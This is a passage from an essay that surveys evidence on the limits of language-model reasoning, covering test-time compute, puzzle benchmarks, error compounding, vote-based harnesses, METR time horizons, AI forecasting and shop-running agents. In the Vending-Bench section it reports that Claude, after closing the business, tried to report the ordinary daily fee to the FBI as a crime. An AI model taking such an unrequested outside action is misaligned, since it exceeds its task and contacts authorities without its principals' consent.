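Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument in 2024 about programs checked by a set of tests. Tests miss some bugs, and weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests than stronger models did. A weak model with unlimited attempts therefore could not always match a strong model's first try. Hariri and colleagues note that accuracy can fall as attempts increase if software picks the highest-scoring answer and the scoring is faulty. With enough answers, a wrong one will probably get a high score because of the fault.

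The 95% chance of success calculated earlier for 300 weak attempts depends on a perfect checker, and few subjects outside mathematics have anything close to one.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured how much recent models gain from extra attempts. They tested five inexpensive models on 350 tasks, giving each model two to four times the usual computation in up to three different ways, and compared the results with one attempt by Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the results for the strongest of the five, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the average cost per task.

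| Tasks | Flash, one attempt | Flash, best result with extra compute | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 76.7% for $0.051 | 86.7% for $0.176 | 95.0% for $0.103 |
| Programming | 99.0% for $0.013 | 99.0% for $0.027 | 93.0% for $0.028 |
| Work in everyday apps | 48.7% for $0.020 | 51.2% for $0.020 | 92.5% for $0.097 |
| Work at a command line | 10.0% for $0.307 | 10.0% for $0.363 | 43.3% for $1.930 |

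In mathematics, extra thinking closed more than half of the gap between Flash and Opus, but by then Flash cost more than Opus. Extra thinking hardly helped in apps or at the command line. A model can't discard an attempt and start again after it has sent the wrong email, so the researchers could only let it compare plans beforehand or review its work along the way. Regular reviews lowered Flash's success rate in the apps to 34.4%.

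Choosing among answers was often the weak point. In programming, all five models wrote three programs for each task and then picked one by reading them. This gave 376 correct submissions out of 500, fewer than when they answered only once. Choosing by running the same programs on the task's examples gave 453 and was cheaper. Many of the lost points came from cases where the model simply returned no usable choice.

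The study tests only a few budgets, so it doesn't trace a full curve of accuracy against thinking time. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, do trace curves, but against the size of the problem. They gave five related reasoning models simple tasks that can be made as long as one likes, such as adding up a list of n numbers or checking whether n brackets match. Accuracy fell roughly as

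e^(−n/ν)

towards a floor, where ν measures how long a problem the model can handle. For addition, ν was about 26 in the smallest model and 364 in the largest, which had 47 times as many adjustable numbers. Doubling a model's size multiplied ν by about 1.6. Larger models could therefore add longer lists, but they needed about as many tokens to do it. The models date from January 2025, and newer ones presumably have a larger ν.

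### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known claim of a hard limit came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps red and blue checkers along a row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. A program checked every move, and the main comparison paired models that differed mainly in whether they wrote a long chain of thought, such as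 Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking.

On the easiest puzzles, the models without long thinking did as well as the thinking models or better, and used far fewer tokens. The thinking models sometimes found the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the thinking models did clearly better. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds of model scored zero, no matter how many attempts they had.

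As puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most of them were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The researchers also tried putting the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. The model still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, although carrying out a known method ought to be much easier than discovering one.

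The most widely read reply was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Models had to list every move, and some apparently stopped because the list would be too long. The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three also had no solution, so a score of zero on them doesn't measure a model's ability to reason.

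Both objections are correct, but they explain only part of the collapse. If a move takes ten tokens to write, 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. But eight disks need only about 2,600, and the models were already beginning to fail there. In River Crossing, Claude failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles with these problems fixed. Models still had trouble at around eight disks, but they solved solvable River Crossing puzzles with more than a hundred pairs. The River Crossing failure, the most dramatic of the four, was therefore largely due to a flaw in the test.

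Third, the comment argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues' own results support this. Claude made over 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but only about four in River Crossing, where each move requires a real choice. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that Claude had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which they wrote easily. This is fairly weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. But it shows that a model can produce the correct method and still make mistakes when carrying it out move by move, as most people would over 32,767 moves.

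### Losing count after twenty swaps

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured how soon models lose track of where they are in a puzzle. In the main puzzle, the model has to put a row of items into a given order by swapping neighbours. For example, CABD becomes ACBD and then ABCD, which takes two swaps. They define a model's *deterministic horizon* as the number of steps at which it solves half of the puzzles.

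The horizon ranged from 19 to 31 steps across twelve models. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, models that wrote out their reasoning solved 17 to 42%. The same models solved 76 to 94% when they could use a program that solves such puzzles exactly.

To explain the curve, the researchers suggest that the chance of a slip grows as the chain of thought gets longer, because the network finds it harder to pick out the current state from everything it has written. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, they put the chance of an error at about 2% at the start, plus a tenth of a percentage point for each step so far. The chance of getting through m steps without an error is then at most

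exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1))

This drops to a half at about 22 steps. A user who wanted 95% reliability could trust the model for only about two.

Guo and colleagues think the limit comes from the architecture, and they tried to overcome it with training. Training a small model on 5,000 ideal solutions improved its score by less than one percentage point. Telling models to think for longer added about one point, and telling them the exact number of swaps added about six. But the training experiment covers only one model, which has 8 billion adjustable numbers. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their horizons may be higher at full effort. The limit also rises slowly with model size. Models with around 70 billion adjustable numbers reached 28 steps, compared with 19 or 20 for models a tenth of the size.

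The theory behind the claim is also weaker than the phrase "information-theoretic limits" in the paper's summary suggests. The researchers estimate that a network like GPT-4o could track vastly more than the 44 bits needed to record the order of 16 items. They conclude that the network does not run out of capacity, and that the link between their capacity theorem and the growing error rate is still unproven.

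The range of 19 to 31 also doesn't apply to every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, while the newer Claude Opus 4.5 reached its halfway point on the swapping puzzle at 27 swaps. A child could solve the swapping puzzle by swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order until none are left. A model using this method would need very little search, so most of the difficulty must come from choosing the method or keeping track of the row's order. Neither this study nor *The Illusion of Thinking* tested models from the second half of 2026, some of which write much better notes for themselves, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3.

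### What a transformer can compute

Mathematicians have also studied what a transformer could do in principle. The network produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred. A longer text gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers. For each token, the network can therefore perform many operations at once but only a limited number in sequence.

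Tracking a shuffle shows why this matters. A conjurer swaps five cups again and again, and you have to say which cup hides the ball and where all the others are. Each swap depends on the result of the one before. Theorists believe, though nobody has proved it, that no network with a fixed number of layers can do this in one go for shuffles of any length. (With three cups it could, for reasons that have to do with the algebra of permutations.)

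A chain of thought removes this obstacle, because the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that the gain depends on how many steps the model can write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of the length.

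The theorem proves that suitable networks exist, but not that training will find one or that the network it finds will get the twentieth swap right. It also assumes a model that can read back everything it has written, while real models can read only a limited amount. Still, it rules out the simplest form of the critics' case, that transformers are inherently incapable of step-by-step reasoning.

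In 2025 Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka argued for a limit that more training and longer thinking would not remove. For a prompt of N tokens, a network of width d performs on the order of N²d operations, so it can't correctly carry out a task that needs more. With 100 tokens and a width of 10,000, that is about 100 million operations, while trying every round trip through 20 cities takes about 6 × 10^16.

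The argument is sound for a model that answers immediately. But when a model writes out its reasoning first, each additional token adds another round of computation, so the total has no fixed limit. The Sikkas reply that some tasks would need more tokens than anyone could pay for. That is true, but a person working by hand couldn't do those tasks either, and no computer could do the hardest of them, so the difficulty is due more to the tasks than to language models. The limit on the network also hardly matters if the model can run code, because the model only has to write the program. For example, a program using a well-known method can find the shortest trip through 20 cities in about 400 million steps, which takes a laptop a few seconds. Vishal Sikka himself has said that components built around a model can overcome the limits he describes.

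### With and without tools

If "current methods" means the model alone, longer thinking adds ability. The theorem implies this, and results from the middle regime of the Apple puzzles show it. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, and it slightly extends the range of problems the model can solve when training concentrates on those it fails. Long problems depend mostly on reliability, so this gain matters more than the pass@k results suggest. The models tested so far could not do long, exact work alone, and whether better training or checking can reduce their error rates enough is a separate question. The evidence suggests a practical limit that moves slowly with scale, but it does not establish a fixed limit.

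In the broad sense, exact work is no longer much of an obstacle, because a program can move the disks and swap the items. Models can still fail to choose the right answer when no good checker exists, or to give the right problem to the right tool. Guo and colleagues' models had a solver that never made a mistake, but they still failed on 6 to 24% of the puzzles because they made errors in giving the puzzle to the solver or in reporting its solution.

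## Can long chains of reasoning be made reliable?

A mathematical proof, a software project and a production plan for the steel industry all take many steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. LeCun argued in 2023 that language models are therefore bound to fail at long answers. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a 100-step proof comes out right 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step proof only about once in 23,000 attempts.

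*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states the two assumptions behind this arithmetic: that every step has the same chance of going wrong, whatever happened before it, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

LeCun applied the formula to tokens, where it clearly fails. Reasoning models often reach the right answer after writing 10,000 tokens. If each token had a 1% chance of ruining the answer, they would succeed less than once in 10^43 attempts. Most tokens can't ruin the answer, because there are many good ways to word a sentence. A model that makes a slip may also notice it a few lines later. The argument is stronger if a step means a decision on which the rest depends, such as a move in a puzzle or a line in a proof.

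Supporters of scaling can also turn the formula around. The number of steps a model completes with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy the figure is 693 steps, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. The last of these gains would raise the score on a test made of single steps by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet the model could handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore think short tests make progress look slower than it is. Critics can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that training will keep dividing the error rate by ten.

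### Voting on every step

A model can revise its first attempt at each step. If it catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, a 1% error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from almost zero to 37%.

A harness can do something similar by asking for each step three times and taking the majority answer. With independent attempts that are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong with probability

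3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%, even if the wrong attempts always agree with each other. A chain of 1,000 steps then succeeds about 74% of the time. With five attempts per step, it succeeds 99% of the time.

Real attempts are not independent, because they come from the same network reading the same prompt. A misleading phrase is likely to mislead all of them. Suppose a model with a 1% error rate misunderstands one step in 200, giving the same wrong answer on every attempt, and the rest of its errors are random slips. Voting removes nearly all the slips but doesn't correct the misunderstandings. The chain of 1,000 steps then succeeds less than 1% of the time, and more votes would hardly help.

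In *2001*, HAL's twin on Earth disagrees with HAL about the antenna, so the two computers don't share every mistake. A developer can't count on two copies of one model to differ in this way.

### Adding up numbers from a list

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the first word is "apple", paired with 14, and the second is "chair", paired with −30, the total is 14 after the first turn and −16 after the second.

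All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model in this part of the study, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

The models also became less accurate as they went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline was not just old mistakes carried forward. To find the cause, they changed the totals in the record of earlier turns. When every earlier total was correct, the models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, apparently because the text had become long. Accuracy fell further when the researchers inserted false totals, and it kept falling as they inserted more.

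They call this *self-conditioning*. They say it happens because training teaches a model to continue text in a likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice. Among models that did not write out their reasoning, larger ones could keep going for more turns, but earlier mistakes affected them at least as much as smaller ones.

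So for these models LeCun's argument was too kind, because their errors made further errors more likely. Reasoning models did much better. Earlier mistakes did not disturb them, and they could do far more additions in one go. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four when it had to answer directly, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. (The swapping puzzle that stopped models after 19 to 31 steps is harder in one respect, because the solver has to choose the moves as well as carry them out.)

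Sinha and colleagues conclude that failing at a long task doesn't show an inability to reason. That seems fair, since few people could add 2,000 numbers in their heads and nobody would call them irrational for failing. But this distinction doesn't help a user who needs the correct total. The researchers also tried combining several outputs produced in parallel, but this didn't bring the gains that a larger model did.

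### A million moves

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had much more success with voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* because they applied it to very small steps. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The Apple researchers' models had begun to fail at around eight disks.

In MAKER, each call to the model covers one move. The model gets only what it needs for that move, such as the current position of the disks, and returns the move and the new position, which the harness passes to the next call. No call includes a long history, so the model has no record of earlier mistakes that could affect its answer.

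For every move, the harness keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of all the others. If each attempt is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong attempts agree, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model gets a move right 99% of the time and the winning answer must lead by three votes, about one move in a million still goes wrong, and the whole run succeeds 34% of the time. A lead of four raises that to 99% and takes only slightly more than four attempts per move. Even a model that is wrong one time in ten would finish the million moves 98% of the time with a lead of eight, at about ten attempts per move. Each extra vote of lead multiplies the length of task the system can handle by 99 in the first case and by nine in the second, so the number of attempts per move grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

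Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without special training in reasoning were good enough. They also tried to make the errors less alike. The harness discarded any answer in the wrong format instead of repairing it, because a model that gets the format wrong has probably made other mistakes too.

The method works only if the steps are small. If the model gets each move right 99% of the time, it gets a block of ten right 90% of the time, a block of 100 right 37% of the time, and a block of 1,000 right once in 23,000 attempts. A harness that voted on blocks of 1,000 moves would have to collect tens of thousands of answers to get a correct one, and more before the correct answer led the vote. Voting would also fail if the model usually made the same mistake on even a single move.

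Someone also has to divide the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues take the division as given and say that how to find good divisions automatically is an open question. The Tower of Hanoi is almost ideal for this approach because a few numbers describe the position completely, each move has one right answer, and any two answers can be checked for an exact match. Byerley's problem with the steel surplus has none of these features. It isn't obvious what the first step would be, and if ten copies of a model proposed ten different sensible plans, a vote couldn't choose between them.

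Isolating steps also prevents a model from detecting earlier mistakes, because it receives only the current position. *LEAD* (2026), which tests isolated steps on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, describes the resulting inability to recover from mistakes as a bottleneck for long reasoning.

A few lines of code could also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues agree, but say they wanted to know whether a system of language models can stay accurate over a very long task. It can, if "current methods" is taken broadly to include the harness around the models. The accuracy came mainly from that harness, so the result is weak evidence of how reliable one model is by itself.

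### Measuring tasks in human time

Most work doesn't come in countable steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person with the relevant skills. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people on software and research tasks, gave models the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's success rate against task length. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. When METR announced the results, it said that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single action.

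A horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks like METR's that would take a person five hours. It does not mean that the model works for five hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in that time.

In 2025 Toby Ord suggested a simple model of these results. It is LeCun's argument with minutes in place of steps. If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task (as measured by human time), its success rate on a task of length t is

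2^(−t/h)

where h is its 50% horizon. The success rate halves with every additional h, as with radioactive decay. To find the 80% horizon, set the expression to 0.8, which gives t = 0.32h. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours should therefore be 80% reliable on tasks of a little over an hour and a half.

Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a much shorter 80% horizon than Ord's model predicts. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Earlier models came closer to the model's prediction, since METR's paper found 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.2.

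It is tempting to read the low ratio as a sign that errors compound even faster than LeCun thought. It actually points the other way. METR's curve has the form

odds of success = (h/t)^β

and the two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58. On a ten-hour task this gives a success rate of 39%, where Ord's model gives 24%. So Opus 4.5 failed more short tasks than a constant risk would predict, and it completed more long ones.

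A mixture of two kinds of task would produce this pattern. Suppose 60% of the tasks suit a model, so that its success rate on them halves with every 20 hours of task length, while on the other 40% it halves with every 30 minutes. The risk per minute is constant within each group, as Ord assumes. But the 50% horizon over all the tasks is 5 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon is 28 minutes, again a ratio of 0.09. If something like this explains the pattern, a user of the model should worry more about which group a task belongs to than about how long it is.

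Both models are discouraging for anyone who wants HAL's dependability. Under Ord's model, Opus 4.5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about four minutes. Extending METR's curve to 99% reliability gives seven seconds. The seven-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the curve is a poor guide so far from its middle. At such high success rates, a few faulty tasks could account for most of the failures.

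### Running out of long tasks

The 50% horizon has also become hard to measure. METR estimated it at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests gave little evidence of its limits.

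The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, but only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. By May it could say only that the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. Its 80% horizon for the same model was about four hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore at most about 0.25, which doesn't fit Ord's prediction either.

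METR's update of 20 November added tasks that would take people much longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. Newsroom America reports that some AI abilities continued to improve exponentially, but Kinniment and colleagues write in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that timing a skilled person on a task that lasts weeks is expensive. Another is that METR's staff have to judge the results of the open-ended tasks themselves.

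The trend also depends on the subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found that in software, mathematics contests and science questions, the 50% horizons were between 50 and more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

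### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Benchmarks give an agent a self-contained task and a clear test of success. Lee notes that tasks at work depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal may change halfway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR's own paper found that models did much worse on its messier tasks.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published from their own research work. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for vague requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Forecasts from benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI (around nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (around six hours). He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly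 between June and October than these forecasts predicted.

Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. A researcher at OpenAI who calls something a 16-minute task is presumably thinking of someone who knows the system. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gaps are only about 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, or seven to eight months of progress at one doubling every four months. Naam knows about this correction but thinks the gap is too large for it to matter much. It seems to account for more of the gap than he allows, although ten is the top of the range, and the correction can't explain why the real horizon grew slowly.

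The comparison is also weak because Naam's benchmark figure is an estimate. It assumes that five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, a rule of thumb applied here to models that METR's tasks can no longer measure well.

The companies' figures also have problems. OpenAI said in September that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI's figures exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and they probably assign harder ones as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. On the other hand, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, while nobody intervenes in METR's tests.

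The success rates OpenAI published in November also allow a rough check of Ord's model outside the benchmark. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. October's 46% on tasks of two to four hours would then imply about 21% on tasks of four to eight hours, but the reported rate was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, compared with a reported 13%. At work, as on METR's tasks, success falls more slowly with task length than it would if errors simply compounded, and reliability on short tasks is worse than performance on long ones would suggest.

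METR's warning about Anthropic's index showed that it takes the gap seriously. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff told METR that research there advanced mainly through people working with AI and much less through AI working alone, though METR saw signs that this would change. A person who reads an agent's work and sends it back supplies the correction that LeCun's formula leaves out, so a laboratory can get a lot of use from agents that would often fail alone.

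### Two agents that score 80%

An agent's average success rate doesn't show how consistently it succeeds at the same task, which matters to anyone relying on it. Suppose two agents each score 80% on a set of 100 tasks. The first completes the same 80 tasks every time and always fails the other 20. The second has an 80% chance on every task, so it may fail today at a task it completed yesterday. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 80 of the tasks, while the second has only a 33% chance of doing so on any given task.

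If the second agent's answers can be compared, repetition makes it more reliable: a majority of five attempts is right at least 94% of the time. The first agent stays at 80% however often it tries, but it is easier to work with once its users know which tasks not to give it. Neither the 50% horizon nor the 80% horizon distinguishes the two agents.

In 2026 Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues proposed measuring these things separately, borrowing from the engineering of aircraft and other systems whose failures can kill people. *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. *Robustness* is whether it copes with small changes, such as a reworded request or a tool that briefly stops working. *Predictability* is whether anyone can tell in advance when it will fail, which also matters for a model that could decline a task it would get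 wrong. They added a fourth measure, *safety*, for how much damage the failures do.

In tests of models from several companies on two sets of agent tasks, reliability had improved only slightly while average accuracy had risen a good deal. The models date from before GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison needs repeating. The result may still hold, though, because developers train agents to succeed on average, and an agent can raise its average by solving new tasks while staying just as erratic on the old ones.

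## Do models choose well when information is incomplete?

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still have chosen the wrong thing to do. To choose well when facts are missing, it has to estimate how likely each possible outcome is and how much each one matters. It also has to judge whether to decide now or find out more first.

Suppose a baker can rent a stall at a fair. She will make £600 if the day is dry and lose £400 if it rains, and she puts the chance of a dry day at 60%. Renting is worth 0.6 × 600 − 0.4 × 400 = £200 on average, so it is better than staying at home. But for an extra £50, the organisers will let her decide that morning, after a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time. If she rents only when it predicts a dry day, she makes 0.48 × 600 − 0.08 × 400 = £256 on average, or £206 after the fee.

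She should therefore pay for the forecast, though the gain is small. If the forecast were right 70% of the time, she would average £204 before the fee and £154 after it, so she would do better to commit now without it. Information is worth buying only if it might change the decision and is accurate enough to justify its price.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasting is the easiest part of this to measure, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

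Forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 1.0 scores 0.30, where lower is better. Nobody can average below 0.21 on such events if chaos or missing facts keep the chance at 70%.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Its *market questions* come from prediction sites such as Polymarket, where people bet on events. Software generates its *dataset questions* from databases of share prices, conflicts and economic figures. Epoch AI explains that the scores are adjusted for difficulty because entrants answer different questions at different times.

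In 2025, the best model tested on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute, which runs the benchmark, projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. It announced probable parity slightly earlier, in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

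The leading system, from the start-up Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The result is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it, because a noisy test could hide a real difference. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions, which often concern one-off events and so depend less on looking up data.

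Two months later, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. These cups are open tournaments with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs took first, second and fifth place on 5 September, and people took third and fourth. Anyone who wins a field that large has had some luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for three AIs in the top five, although systems built on the same few language models probably make similar forecasts and so do well or badly together.

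The cup also didn't compare the AIs with a selected team of human forecasters. Metaculus made that comparison in four successive quarters up to mid-2025, and its professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots each time, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The professionals' lead was wider in the last quarter than in the first. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would not pass the professionals until mid-2027.

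Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) reported Brier scores on market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI, and described the AI's error rate as about 50% larger. The Brier score squares errors, which widens the relative gap; the typical miss was about 20 percentage points for superforecasters and 24 for the AI. After the July announcement, the company's *Not So Fast* objected that superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so improving AI systems were being compared with an old human record. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but the objection is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same problem among its caveats. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

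### Beating the price

Entrants on ForecastBench see the market's current price when they answer a market question. If bettors put the chance of a merger at 70%, an entrant can answer 70% and score well without knowing anything about the companies. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how many entrants beat the price they saw. As of 11 August, 442 had done worse. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for running 527 tests, about 26 of which would look like wins by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

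*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint by Vaticinus Research, goes further and reports that two years of scaling had not increased the information leading models add beyond the market price, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. But the figure for superforecasters comes from a single round of questions. The preprint's claim is also about language models, so it leaves open how much a system like Cassi's can add to them.

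Betting returns give some evidence on the other side. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, the firm behind the fifth-placed AI, bets only where its system's forecasts imply that the market is wrong, and that its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June. A few months of returns from one portfolio can't rule out luck. The newspaper also describes a developer at the forecasting firm Preseen who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it isn't typical.

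Copying a price can be a sensible way to decide because, as Hayek argued, prices pool what many people know. But a machine that depends on prices is relying on people's judgement, and it would have nothing to copy on a question nobody has bet on.

The AIs' main advantage may be diligence. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He thinks people often rely on judgement because analysis would take them too long, and that a machine can do the analysis. He also finds that the agents are sometimes overconfident and sometimes combine probabilities incorrectly, and he compares the tournaments to exhibition matches.

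These systems, with their search tools and combined models, are now close to the modest standard on questions of this kind. To choose well, however, a decision-maker also has to know what would happen under each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such *conditional* questions about a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts expected gradual improvement and thought AIs still trailed the best superforecasters.

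Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Shops often cut prices when trade is slow, so a forecaster who learns that a shop has cut its prices may rightly predict low sales. But the owner wants to know whether cutting prices would raise sales, which is a question about causes. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" would have had to answer the same kind of question for every instruction they gave.

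### Running a shop

Running a shop requires making decisions as well as forecasts. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending-machine business called Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson described in February 2025. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's spot. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. None of these tasks is difficult, but the model has to keep doing them for months of simulated time.

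Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, while the one person who tried it, without practice, made $844 in five hours. But Claude's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Models typically went wrong by assuming that an order had arrived because its delivery date had come, though they could easily have checked the stock first. When they couldn't find the goods, some never recovered. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, saw the daily fee still leaving its account, and tried to report the charges to the FBI as a financial crime.

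Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025, with a full year of trading, suppliers who overcharge and customers who demand refunds. Gemini 3 Pro initially led with an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs gave no human result this time but estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. So newer models had become much better at staying in business, but they still missed most of the available profit.

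Anthropic tried the same thing with real goods in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. It also let customers talk it into a discount for Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

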